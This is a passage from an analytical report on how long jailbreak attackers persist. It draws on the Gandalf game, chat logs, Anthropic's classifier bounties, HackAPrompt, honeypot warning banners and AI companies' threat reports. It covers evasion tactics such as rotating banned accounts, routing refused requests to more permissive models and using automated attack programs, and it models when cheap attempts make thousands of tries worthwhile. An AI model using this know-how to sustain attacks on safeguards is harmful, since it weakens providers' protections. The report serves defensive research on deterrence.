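| 2nd | 55% | 18% | 41% |
| 5th | 15% | 63% | 19% |
| 10th | 9.3% | 98% | 1.9% |
| 20th | 8.3% | Nearly 100% | 1.0% |

After ten failures, about 9% of the attackers remain, and 99% of them belong to the persistent group. The quitting rate has fallen from 45% to about 2% only because nearly all the others have left.

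The average over all failures is misleading here. Casual attackers fail twice on average before quitting and persistent ones fail 100 times, so the whole population averages 11.8 failures per quit. That is a quit rate of 8.5% per failure, which hardly any attacker has. The 6% estimate for Gandalf could come from a similar mixture.

A provider can forecast when attackers will stop without knowing why the quitting rate falls after repeated failures. For an account with ten failures, it can use the quitting rate of past accounts after ten failures. The cause matters when the provider wants to change what people do. An early warning might stop people before they become committed if failure itself makes them stubborn, but if the persistent attackers were persistent from the start, it might mostly remove people who were about to leave anyway.

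A researcher would have to follow the same people through several efforts to tell these explanations apart. Someone who keeps trying through fifty refusals in March but gives up after two in April does not have a fixed quitting rate. The Gandalf data cannot distinguish between the explanations because each player normally quits only once.

### What users do after a refusal

Public chat logs include people who never entered a jailbreak contest. *RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) uses these logs to estimate how a refusal affects whether the user sends another message. Language models' outputs involve some randomness, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another. Comparing such conversations comes close to running an experiment in which users are refused at random.

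The logs came from two public research sites and covered 15 models. Kireyev kept only conversations whose first message showed some sign of risky content. Thirteen samples, each covering one model on one set of conversations, had enough data for precise estimates. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

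Users also stop when they get what they asked for. In the largest sample, where the model was a version of GPT-4 Turbo, only 36–41% of users sent another message after it complied. Counting everyone who stops after a refusal as discouraged would therefore greatly exaggerate the refusal's effect.

Most people who did write again after a refusal kept trying. Kireyev had a language model classify 3,046 of these follow-up messages. Of those that weren't blank, 58% retried or reworded the refused request and another 20% escalated to jailbreak-style tactics. When the model had answered the request, only 6.5% of follow-ups used such tactics.

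By contrast, GPT-3.5 users in one sample seemed about 8 points more likely to continue after a refusal, although the uncertainty ranged from −6 to +22. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different users, the estimate fell to about 2 points. Repeated attempts by the same people produced most of the apparent effect, so a persistent minority can change the average for a whole model.

The study looks only as far as the next message, so it does not measure whether people quit. A person who leaves one conversation may open another. In the GPT-4 Turbo sample, 93% of the 36,410 conversations came from internet addresses that appeared more than once. Kireyev describes a user who sent nearly the same prompt twice in a month, leaving the first conversation when the model refused and continuing the second when it answered. A provider that looked at each conversation separately would have concluded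 that the user gave up after the first.

A researcher could partly recover the longer sequences for one of the two sites, WildChat, because its data include the time of each conversation and a scrambled version of the user's internet address. This method would lose track of people who changed networks and treat people who shared one as the same user. The other site, LMSYS, released neither times nor user identifiers.

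Many of the people in these logs were not jailbreakers. The risk threshold was low, and the examples include role-play and a parody of a children's film. The logs may also contain more jailbreak attempts than a commercial service's logs would, because public research sites let people stay anonymous (Jin, Liu and colleagues, *JailbreakHunter*, 2024).

Ordinary customers seem to give up much faster than Gandalf players. Kireyev cites research on a banking chatbot in which about 45% of long-term departures followed a single failed exchange, and 90% followed three or fewer. Bank customers can phone instead, and they probably don't enjoy the failed exchanges.

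### Bounties and public contests

Contests with prizes attract more determined people. Anthropic has run several to test its classifiers for questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a private bounty programme that Anthropic says lasted two months. Participants had to get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. The programme offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that worked on all ten, and smaller payments for partial success. Participants sent in 113 reports and earned $95,000 in total, but nobody found a universal jailbreak.

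A public challenge with eight levels, each with one question, followed from 3 to 10 February 2025. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* lists the prizes as $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels with different jailbreaks and $20,000 for the first to do it with a single one. The Decoder (2025) reported that someone passed all eight within six days. Four teams shared $55,000.

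Later, Cunningham and colleagues had testers attack four more versions of the classifiers. The table combines all six tests.

| Test | People | Prompts | Estimated hours | Universal jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First bounty | 183 active | Not published | 4,720 | 0 |
| Public challenge | 339 | Over 300,000 | 3,700 | 1 |
| Separate checks on questions and answers | Not published | 695,000 | Not published | 4 |
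| One classifier reading both together | Not published | 226,000 | Not published | 1 |
| Cheaper two-stage version | Not published | 569,000 | Not published | 0 |
| Final version for everyday use | Not published | 198,000 | Over 1,700 | 0 |

Bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version. Experts working outside the bounty found some, but they needed a lot of effort and automated tools. The prompt count for the final version comes from CNAS.

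Active participants in the first bounty spent an average of about 26 hours each, and those in the public challenge about 11. Both figures are rough. Sharma and colleagues estimated hours for the bounty by dividing time into blocks and counting every block in which a participant sent a prompt. They chose the block length to match the hours that 69 participants reported, and people may overstate how long they worked. The plausible range for total hours is 3,242 to 7,417.

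The averages also leave out the people who gave up first. Anthropic invited 405 people to the bounty but counted only 183 as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 prompts and been blocked at least three times. This threshold is sensible for measuring serious testing, but it excludes the early period when most people may quit.

The published results of these tests don't show when participants stopped. Anthropic could probably find this out for the first bounty, since the logs it used to estimate hours must also contain each person's last prompt. It would then have to separate those who gave up from those who stopped because they had been paid.

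An older contest, HackAPrompt, shows that people may also keep going after they have succeeded. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (2023) reports that contestants solved nine of its ten challenges within the first few days and never solved the tenth. They still made 41,596 formal submissions, of which 83% worked, and tried 560,161 prompts in a practice area, of which fewer than 8% worked. Submissions declined only slowly, and near the deadline contestants worked hard on the length of their prompts.

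In much of that activity, contestants were competing for a better score rather than persisting after failure. Researchers also can't infer a quitting rate from the slow decline in submissions, because newcomers can replace people who leave. To measure that rate, they would have to link each contestant's prompts and distinguish attempts on unsolved challenges from attempts to improve on solved ones.

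### Hours per jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to jailbreak a model. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* found a 40-fold difference in that time between two models released six months apart, which fits the rise from ten minutes to seven hours that Davies reported. The same model may also be much harder to jailbreak for some purposes than others. Davies gives five hours for help with biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

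A more recent figure is similar. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that the institute's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model.

These figures show how well the models resist attack, but they don't show how long attackers will persist. The testers are professionals who have found a weakness in every system they have tested, so the published times include no case of someone giving up. Six hours is about 27 times as long as the average Gandalf player spent on the game, but a skilled tester gets further in an hour than most players would. A criminal might also keep trying for six hours.

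Averages taken only from successful attempts can make a jailbreak look easier than it is. Suppose ten people attack a model. One succeeds after 20 hours and the other nine give up after 40. The average time to success is 20 hours, but the group spent 380 hours to get one jailbreak. A newcomer who planned to work for 20 hours would probably fail.

The same problem affects the results of Cunningham and colleagues. The four testers who found the universal jailbreaks in the third row of the table reported that these took an average of 27 hours. But testers sent 695,000 prompts in all, or about 174,000 for each universal jailbreak. At one prompt a minute, a person would send only about 1,600 in 27 hours. Unless the four successful testers automated their work, nearly all the prompts came from testers who found no universal jailbreak.

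### Records that end too soon

A record of jailbreak attempts can end because a contest closes, a ban takes effect or the attacker opens a new account. Statisticians call such a record censored because it ends before the event they want to measure, which here is the attacker's decision to stop.

Suppose 100 people have each failed five times. After the fifth failure, 20 give up, 50 try again, and the contest ends before the other 30 decide. The quitting rate is 50% if those 30 are counted as quitting and 20% if they are counted as continuing. Analysts usually leave them out of the calculation for the fifth failure, which gives 20 out of 70, or 29%, but still include them in the calculations for the first four.

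This solution works if the 30 would have behaved like the other 70. That assumption may be reasonable when a deadline cuts people off at random points, but deadlines also change behaviour, as the rush at the end of HackAPrompt suggests. Prizes can also affect when people stop. In Anthropic's public challenge, the first person to pass all eight levels won $10,000. After that, the others had less reason to continue with separate jailbreaks, even if they were as patient as before.

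The closing date can also change the apparent result. On 9 February, a day before the challenge closed, Jan Leike of Anthropic said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. HackerOne's final results include one team that did. If the challenge had ended a day earlier, it might have been recorded as 3,700 hours without a universal jailbreak.

Bans are especially likely to cut short the records of the most capable attackers. Pfister and colleagues looked at winning Gandalf sessions in which the last prompt had got past every separate defence. They calculated that closing a session after three blocked prompts would have stopped 75% of those attacks. A provider with that rule would see most of these sessions end at the third block, even though the players in the game kept trying and won. If it counted such users as having given up, it would underestimate how persistent its most capable attackers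 were.

A provider also has to decide how long someone must go without an attempt before they count as having quit. If the limit is one week, people who only try at weekends may appear to quit and return repeatedly, but a six-month limit means the estimate will be out of date before it is ready.

### How contestants differ from criminals

Anthropic selected its first testers partly for qualities that affect persistence. It had a language model grade applicants on effort, skill and ethics, and invited those with the highest scores. Most had some jailbreaking experience. They could expect to be paid for good work and had permission to attack.

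Someone planning a crime has no such permission and risks losing an account or attracting the police, so fear might make them stop sooner than a contestant. But a contestant who gives up loses only the chance of a prize. The crime may be worth far more than $15,000 to the person planning it, and they may have no other way to commit it without the answer.

Bounty testers and criminals also have different alternatives. The bounty paid only for breaking one system, so a tester who found it too hard could not earn the money by breaking another. A criminal who only needs the information can try a different model, and might abandon a well-protected one within minutes. Contest data may therefore overstate how long criminals stay with one model and understate how long some of them keep trying across several.

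### Testing a theory of stopping

None of the studies of games, chat logs and contests described here fitted prospect theory or quantal response to data on when jailbreakers stop and then tested the result on new data, and no other published study appears to have done so.

The Gandalf data are public and would allow a first test. A researcher could fit a behavioural model to players who faced GPT-3.5 and use it to predict when players who faced GPT-4o-mini would quit. Because the game assigned the language models at random, the two groups should start out equally patient. The comparison becomes less reliable after the first level, since more casual players may have dropped out against one language model than against the other.

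A fair test would compare prospect theory and quantal response with models that assume almost nothing about psychology, such as the two-group model, with its fixed quitting rates, or a table of how many players had quit after each number of failures. At Gandalf's second level, the estimated quitting rates hardly differed between the two OpenAI models, so a forecast that left out the OpenAI model's strength might do well there. Prospect theory or quantal response would have to predict quitting better than these simpler methods to justify the extra assumptions.

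Even a successful forecast would not show that loss aversion made players quit, because the game did not include questions about how likely they thought they were to win or how much they cared.

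## Whether refusals, warnings and bans make people stop

Gandalf players risked only time when they tried again. A jailbreaker can also lose an account, and a provider can make that threat explicit with a warning. The threat may make people stop, but it may also make them more careful or cause displacement, where they move to another account or another company's model.

Criminologists distinguish between absolute deterrence, where the threat of punishment makes someone stop offending altogether, and restrictive deterrence, where it makes them offend less, or differently, without stopping. Testa, Maimon and colleagues (2017), in *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers*, applied the idea of restrictive deterrence, which they took from Gibbs (1975) and Jacobs (2010), to hackers. A jailbreaker who cuts back from twenty attempts an evening to three has not quit, so the quitting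 rate doesn't reflect the change. If the three attempts are also less obvious, the provider may find this person harder to catch.

### Warning banners on hacked computers

The best experiments on warnings used computers that researchers had set up for strangers to break into. *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System* (Maimon, Alper and colleagues, 2014) reports two of them. Some computers displayed a warning banner to intruders, and the others did not. The first experiment recorded 1,058 break-ins on 86 computers, and the second recorded 3,768 on 502. On the computers with a banner, it appeared at every break-in, according to CrimeSolutions' *Program Profile*, so returning intruders saw it again.

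The banner made intruders leave sooner, though not immediately, and it did not reduce the number of break-ins. Crime and Justice Research Alliance's *David Maimon* explains that both first and repeated break-ins were shorter on computers with the banner. This is restrictive deterrence, and a provider that measured only the length of visits, or only how often people came back, could easily misread it.

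The banner's effect on repeated break-ins was weaker on computers with a lot of bandwidth. Expected utility theory can explain this without assuming that attackers are biased, because a fast connection probably makes a hijacked computer more useful, and the same threat then has to outweigh a larger benefit. If jailbreakers respond in the same way, warnings will be less effective the more capable the model is.

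A shorter visit is not always less harmful, since an intruder in a hurry can still copy files. Two follow-up experiments therefore looked at what intruders did once inside. Wilson, Maimon and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of a Surveillance Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, tested whether a surveillance message affected intruders' use of commands. Testa and colleagues varied both the banner and the intruder's level of access. They measured the use of commands for moving around the computer and for changing file permissions, according to *Ruminations on Warning Banners, Deterrence, and System Intrusion Research* (2017), a commentary on their study.

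An attacked computer records only what happens on it, so it would not show whether an intruder who left early because of the banner moved on to someone else's machine, as some might have. These intruders had also already broken in, whereas most jailbreakers who receive a warning have not yet succeeded and may have less to protect by leaving.

### Warnings shown to people searching for illegal material

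A much larger trial on the UK version of Pornhub showed a warning to people who searched for child sexual abuse material. In many cases a chatbot called reThink also appeared and directed them to a confidential helpline. Two British child protection charities, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Lucy Faithfull Foundation, developed the chatbot, and researchers led by the University of Tasmania evaluated it in 2024.

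During a trial on Pornhub, searches for child abuse videos triggered 4,400,960 warnings, according to WIRED's *A Pornhub Chatbot Stopped Millions From Searching for Child Abuse Videos*. The Internet Watch Foundation's *reThink Chatbot evaluation* reports that the trial's chatbot appeared 2.8 million times between March 2022 and August 2023. Searches for the material fell over that period. NWG Network reports that in 82% of sessions, people made no further search of this kind after a single warning.

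The trial had no control group, so nobody knows how many of those people would have stopped anyway. People searched again after the warning in 18% of sessions. If the figure would have been 40% without the warning, the warning cut repeated searching by more than half. If it would have been 20%, the reduction was a tenth, and if it would have been 18%, the warning had no effect. Pornhub bans the material, so some people may have left because they expected to find nothing, not because the warning worried them.

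The overall fall in searches is also hard to interpret. People may have stopped looking, switched to words that did not trigger the warning, or gone to another site. One person can have several sessions, so someone who stopped after one search on Monday could have returned on Tuesday.

*reThink Chatbot*, the evaluators' presentation of their results, calls the messages a success but notes that their effect diminished over time, and recommends changing the warning page. It also counts 1,656 requests for details of the charity's services, or about one for every 1,700 times the chatbot appeared, along with 490 visits to the helpline's website and 68 callers who had used the chatbot. The fading effect may be the most useful finding for an AI provider, because a warning that works in its first month could have little effect by its twelfth.

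### What refused and banned users did next

AI companies' threat reports describe real attackers, many of whom carried on after a setback. The table gives four examples from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

| Who | Setback | What they did next |
|---|---|---|
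| "Stop News", a Russian propaganda operation | OpenAI disrupted it in 2024 | Returned with new accounts, made fewer images and used other companies' tools for video |
| A user linked to Chinese law enforcement | ChatGPT refused to help plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi | Apparently ran the campaign without ChatGPT, then asked it to edit a progress report about two weeks later |
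| The operator of a platform that gave virologists covert access to AI models | Anthropic banned its accounts in May 2026 | Regained access within days |
| Zhipu, a Chinese AI company | Fable's safeguards hampered its attempts to copy the model's hacking abilities | Gave up on Fable and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's best model |

A provider that looked only at the original account, or only at Fable, could have recorded all four as having stopped. Zhipu did stop attacking Fable, but Anthropic reports that Zhipu's employees chose the other models because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

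Users who were refused often asked for something milder. One propagandist wanted Claude to name real people as militants and, after Claude refused, settled for a story based on anonymous sources. Another, building an election-manipulation platform, negotiated softer wording. OpenAI describes a malware developer who could not get malicious programs from ChatGPT and asked for harmless-looking components instead. These people adapted, but some got less than they had wanted.

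Displacement can also reduce harm if people move to a less capable model. Anthropic found a researcher using Claude to plan experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. The company's classifiers blocked this work on stronger models, so the researcher spent weeks on two of its weakest ones, which Anthropic judged had helped only a little. The opposite risk arose on the virologists' platform, whose developer built a system that automatically sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's more permissive model. Its users therefore no longer had to decide what to do after a refusal.

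Attackers do not always choose the least protected model. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI describes two Chinese propaganda operations that used ChatGPT, which is not available in China, instead of a Chinese model. OpenAI could not tell why, but the operators may have preferred the quality of its output or been used to it.

A provider may not notice when a banned user returns. OpenAI had banned the ChatGPT account of a shooter who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. CP24's *Tumbler Ridge shooter had second ChatGPT account after ban* (2026) reports that the company found a second account only after police released the shooter's name. OpenAI told the Canadian government that it already had a system for detecting banned users who open new accounts. The reports do not describe this as a jailbreak, but a jailbreaker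 could escape notice in the same way.

#### Why the reports do not give a return rate

None of these reports gives the share of banned users who return. OpenAI writes that scam centres "very often" try to restart after a disruption, but gives no count. Anthropic says its cases are the most notable activity it has found, not typical misuse. Its separate study of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity included only accounts with enough detail for a thorough assessment. People who make a few attempts and leave are unlikely to appear in either the cases or the study.

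Suppose a provider bans 1,000 people. Of these, 700 give up and 300 open new accounts, but the provider recognises only 60 of the 300. Its records show a return rate of 6%, when the true rate is 30%. Someone who read only the provider's published case studies might think that nearly everyone returns, because people who give up after a ban are rarely interesting enough to write about.

### What loss aversion adds to deterrence

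Ordinary deterrence, as in Becker's theory of crime, does not require loss aversion. Loss aversion can make a threat stronger, but only if the offender values what they would lose.

If each attempt carries a 2% risk of a ban, someone whose account is worth $200 to them has an expected loss of $4 per attempt, which standard loss aversion makes feel like $9. For someone with a throwaway account worth $2, the expected loss is 4 cents and feels like 9 cents. Anthropic caught a propagandist in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts. It also banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. For attackers like these, a ban is a business expense, much like the lost time that Clymer and colleagues count in their safety case.

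A threat to close accounts should therefore work best on people who have paid for their account, keep past work in it and rely on it. Many of them will be harmless, like a security consultant testing a client's network. A stern warning could drive the consultant away without stopping a dedicated attacker.

A ban also ends the threat of losing that account. The attacker may then discover that replacing it takes five minutes, which makes the next threat weaker. A final warning should make attackers cautious if they still think of the account as theirs, but it could backfire if they already consider it lost, because they may use it as much as possible before it closes. As in the hacking experiments, prospect theory predicts either response, depending on the attacker's reference point.

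#### Near misses and unexplained refusals

A near miss is a failure that looks close to a success. On a slot machine, two matching symbols out of three don't help predict the next spin, so a player who takes them as encouragement is making a mistake. But a jailbreaker who gets half an answer before a classifier cuts it off may have learned that part of the approach worked. Continuing could then be sensible, and would reflect bias only if the attacker became more hopeful than the evidence justified.

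Some near misses come from the design of the safeguard. A classifier that stops an answer halfway through shows the attacker more than one that blocks the request at the start. An answer from a weaker model may satisfy the attacker, or it may encourage more attempts by suggesting that a better answer is within reach.

An attacker who gets an unexplained refusal has to guess whether the cause might be the topic, the wording or, as in some of the public chat logs, chance. If chance is plausible, resending the request makes sense and takes little effort. A clear explanation could remove the hope that resending will work, but the attacker could also learn from it what to change. The safest explanation is probably one that rules out the whole topic without revealing what triggered the block, for example that the model does not help with this subject on any unverified account. The security consultant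 would also know from this to apply for verification instead of rewording the request.

### A randomised test of warnings

A provider could test which of these effects matter by randomly varying its warnings. Every group would keep the same safeguards, so nobody would get easier access to dangerous answers. The provider would exclude anyone who seemed to pose a serious danger from the experiment, and ban or report them as usual.

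Accounts could enter the trial at their first block. The provider would then vary three things independently:

| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Wording | Plain refusal; "you will lose your account if you continue"; "you will keep your account if you stop" |
| Timing | Message after the first block; message after the third |
| Delay | User can send another message immediately; user must wait ten minutes |

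The two warnings state the same rule, so an attacker who follows expected utility theory should respond to both in the same way. If more people stop when the message mentions losing the account, that would be evidence for loss aversion. If both warnings stop the same number of people, and more than the plain refusal does, ordinary deterrence is enough to explain the result.

The delay tests whether people are acting on impulse, since an impulsive person may lose interest within ten minutes while someone with a plan will wait. Because a delay also leaves less time for further attempts that evening, the provider should compare how many people ever try again rather than how many attempts they make that night.

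To test whether a ban has more effect when the account is worth more, the provider would also have to vary the account's value. It could give a random selection of all new customers some credit that they would lose if banned. Among customers who later ran into the safeguards, it could then compare those who had received the credit with those who had not. Comparing old accounts with new ones would not be enough, because their owners differ in other ways.

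If 30% of attackers stop after a plain refusal, the trial would need about 350 attackers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40%, and about 3,800 in each group to detect a rise to 33%. The provider should decide who counts as an attacker from what they did before seeing any message, since the message may change what they do afterwards. It should also run the trial for months, because the effect of the Pornhub warnings faded.

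Displacement could still make a useless warning look effective. Suppose 1,000 attackers get a warning and 1,000 do not, and 300 in each group give up. The other 700 in each group carry on, all with the same accounts except for 200 warned attackers, who switch to accounts that the provider cannot link to them. The provider would record quitting rates of 50% in the warned group and 30% in the unwarned group, although the warning did not make any more people stop.

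The provider could reduce this error by searching new accounts for the same projects and asking other companies to do the same, though each method would miss some people. Companies already cooperate like this on a small scale. OpenAI has linked an operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 to one that OpenAI had disrupted the year before, and a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a propaganda campaign in Kenya.

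A developer could observe displacement directly by giving paid testers several models to attack, warning a random half of them on one model, and docking the pay of anyone banned from it. The developer would then see whether the warned testers stopped altogether or moved to another model.

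## Automated attackers and misuse without visible probing

Tiredness, frustration and fear of a ban can end a series of jailbreak attempts only if a person makes the attempts and feels each failure. A ten-minute delay, for example, may put off an impatient person but not a program. Software now does much of the work of jailbreaking, which is one reason some researchers prefer to plan for the worst case. Behavioural models of human attackers apply less as attackers automate more of that work.

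### What the attacker hands over

People who paste in jailbreaks that others have found still send each message themselves and can still lose their accounts, but they put in almost no effort. They also learn little from a refusal, because they may not know why the text should work. They will probably stop when they have nothing left to paste. If so, their quitting rate depends less on their patience than on how many jailbreaks are circulating, and it could jump on the day a provider blocks a popular one.

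A person who runs an attack program chooses the target and sets a limit, and can then leave the program running unattended. An agent, a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, makes more of the decisions. It chooses what to try next, and may conclude by itself that it has succeeded or that the goal is out of reach.

| | Pasting in a jailbreak | Running a program | Using an agent |
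|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Matters little, because attempts are few | None | None |
| Effort | Almost none | Mostly before the first attempt | Little, even at the start |
| Fear of loss | Same as for any user | Price of a new account | Price of a new account |
| Learning from failure | Little | Whatever the program is built to do | The agent revises its approach |
| Who decides to stop | The person, after each failure | The program at its limit, then the person | The agent, within limits the person sets |

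### The Crucible study

The best public evidence on how automation affects persistence comes from Crucible, a free site where people practise attacking language models by solving security puzzles. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 challenges. People solved 69.5% of the challenges on which they used automation and 47.6% of those they attacked only by hand.

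The paper reports that about 3–5% of users automated their attempts, and only 347 of roughly 6,600 pairings of a person with a challenge involved any automation. People succeeded in 76.9% of the 160 pairings where they relied on automation alone, and in 63.1% of the 187 where they also worked by hand.

The number of attempts differed far more than the success rate. People who automated made an average of 472.5 attempts on a challenge, compared with 8.0 for people working by hand. (The paper calls these averages per session, but they match the total number of attempts only if they are averages per person and challenge.)

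As a rough estimate from these figures, people working by hand gave up about once in every 14 failures (7%), close to the estimate for Gandalf. With automation, they gave up about once in every 1,500 failures. Automation also took about 680 attempts for each solved challenge, compared with 17 by hand.

People chose whether to automate, so the study can't show how much automation would help a typical attacker. Few people would write a program for a puzzle they could solve in two minutes, so automated attempts were probably aimed at harder challenges, which would make automation look less effective than it is. But people who automate are probably also more skilled and determined, which would make it look more effective. For example, someone who loses interest after three tries never writes a program and is counted as a manual failure.

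The gap in persistence also comes partly from how the researchers classified sessions. In the first step, they labelled any session with more than 1,000 attempts as automated and any session with ten or fewer as manual. The averages also depend heavily on a few people, one of whom made 37,698 attempts.

Automation did not help much on the hardest challenge. About 16 of the 311 people who tried it used automation, and only one of them appears to have solved it.

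### The worked example with cheap attempts

An attacker does not need to be stubborn to make thousands of attempts, if each one costs very little. The unbiased attacker in the earlier worked example made 48 attempts at a prize worth 100. Suppose the prize and the 2% risk of a ban stay the same, but an attempt now costs 0.01 instead of 1, and a lost account costs 1 instead of 50 because the attacker can replace it. After n failures, the attacker continues if

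100/(n + 2) > 0.01 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.03

This attacker makes 3,332 attempts before stopping and loses about 67 accounts. If 0.01 stands for five cents, roughly the price of a short exchange with Fable 5.2, the prize is worth $500 and a new account costs $5. The attacker would spend about $167 on attempts and $333 on accounts.

Cheaper attempts and cheaper accounts have little effect unless they occur together. The attacker makes 98 attempts if attempts are cheap but an account is still worth 50, and 97 if accounts are cheap but each attempt still costs 1. A provider can do little about the cost of writing messages once software writes them, but making accounts hard to replace, for example through identity checks, would prevent most of the increase in attempts.

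Loss aversion matters much less here than the fall in costs. If the operator weighed every cost 2.25 times as heavily, they would still make 1,480 attempts.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

Thousands of attempts are worth making only if the later ones still have some chance. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

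1 − (1 − p)^k

Real success rates usually grow more slowly than this. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads. Claude Opus 4.5 is about a year old. The table compares the benchmark results with the formula and with an invented mixture of easy and hard cases.

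| Attempts | Measured success | If every attempt had a 4.7% chance | If half the cases had a 10% chance per attempt and half 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 5% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 33% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 55% |

The mixture comes closer to the measured results at 100 attempts because easy cases succeed early and the remaining cases are harder. Similarly, quitting rates fall when casual attackers leave first, because the remaining attackers are less likely to quit.

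Researchers have tried to describe this slowdown with a general law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) discusses earlier findings that average success follows a power law in the number of attempts. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, distinguish two patterns. When an attack is weak compared with the model's safety training, the share of requests that are still unsuccessful after k attempts is roughly

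C × k^(−ν)

where C and ν are constants that researchers fit to the data. If ν is 0.3, ten times as many attempts only halve the failures. When the attack is strong enough that even the best-protected request has some minimum chance of succeeding, the formula gains a factor of e^(−μk), and failures disappear much faster.

Biroli (2026) disputes both patterns in *Escaping Alignment*. In Biroli's model, ν rises slowly with the number of attempts, and the apparent switch to faster growth could come from testing on a limited set of requests. The Gray Swan figures are consistent with a rising ν, since failures fell by 30% over the first tenfold increase in attempts and by 44% over the second, but three data points are too few to settle the question. Biroli fitted the model to at most 100 attempts per request and used it to predict success rates at 10,000. The tests used small open models and made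 each attempt without using the results of earlier ones, so the findings may not apply to an agent that revises its approach.

When an attacker should stop depends heavily on whether the hardest requests are impossible or only very difficult. Suppose an attacker has one request and knows that it is equally likely to come from either half of the mixture in the table. If each attempt costs 2 in total and the prize is worth 100, the attacker should give up after 14 failures, because by then the request is probably a hard one. If each attempt costs 0.03, the attacker should never give up, because even a 0.1% chance at the prize is worth 0.1. If the hard requests were impossible, however, this second attacker should stop after 56 failures.

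A model's resistance to prompt injection can vary widely between settings. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

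Even a long run of failures is limited evidence. Willison (2026), a software developer, discusses a public prompt-injection challenge in which 6,000 attempts failed, and points out that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through. If all the attempts had been equally likely to succeed, 6,000 failures would suggest a chance of success of at most about 0.05% per attempt, but that limit doesn't apply to a better attempt that nobody has made yet.

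### Do language-model agents have biases of their own?

An agent that plans its own attempts might have biases that a defender could measure. Language models are trained on human writing, so they could have picked up human biases in decision-making.

Recent tests mostly find much less loss aversion in models than in people. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, had nine models choose between sure amounts and gambles of up to £12. Estimates of λ ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, well below the standard human value of 2.25. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found values of about 1 in some Qwen reasoning models, and *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) found values above 1 in some models and below 1 in others.

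Loss aversion can also disappear from one version of a model to the next. In *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave four generations of OpenAI models the same gambling task. GPT-3.5 was more loss-averse than the human comparison group, GPT-4 and GPT-4o were about as loss-averse as the humans, and GPT-4.1 gave losses less weight than gains.

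The text in the prompt also affects measured loss aversion. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry without understanding*, estimated λ at 1.09 for GPT-4o when the prompt included no abstract. The estimate rose to 1.79 when they told it to answer from the abstract of a paper reporting strong loss aversion in people, and was 1.04 with a paper reporting almost none. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) is more favourable to prospect theory and finds that the theory's framing effects appear in language models. But these effects also depend on how the researcher describes the scenario, so they would be hard to use against an attacker who writes the agent's instructions.

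#### Sunk costs

The results on sunk-cost bias are conflicting. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, found essentially no such bias in gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, across 12 combinations of wording, scenario and personality. In people, the same kind of test produces a difference of about 35 percentage points. However, Bose's scenarios stated that continuing had poor prospects, which made the right choice easy to see.

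In *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) gave OpenAI's o4-mini a classic business exercise, dividing $20 million between two parts of a company. When the part that had received an earlier investment was doing badly, the model gave that part an average of $4.65 million if it had made the earlier investment itself and $5.18 million if someone else had. People, by contrast, tend to give more when the first decision was their own.

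The model became far more committed to failing choices in other circumstances. When two copies discussed the decision as equals, they stuck with the failing choice in 99.2% of trials, compared with 46.2% when one copy only advised the other. A single copy put about 69% of the money into a failing division after its instructions cast it as an executive who had championed that division for over 20 years. The instructions also tied the executive's stock options to the division, so self-interest could explain some of that commitment.

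An experiment on search agents is closer to jailbreaking. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave nine models a research question and a record of ten steps already taken. In some trials the steps led down a dead end, and in others they covered irrelevant documents at similar length. Eight of the nine models were less likely to switch to a productive line of search after the dead end than after the irrelevant documents. The drop was 63.5 percentage points for Qwen3-Next, an open model from Alibaba, and 15 points for Claude Opus 5.

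In a separate comparison, describing the earlier work as the model's own rather than someone else's made no detectable difference. This counts against a human-like attachment to one's own past work and suggests that the models were mainly following the direction of the text in the prompt. An attacking agent might likewise spend too long on one approach, particularly if its record of failed attempts stays in its context. But the experiment allowed each model only 12 more actions before it had to answer, so it measured whether models changed approach, not whether they gave up.

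#### Models that could walk away

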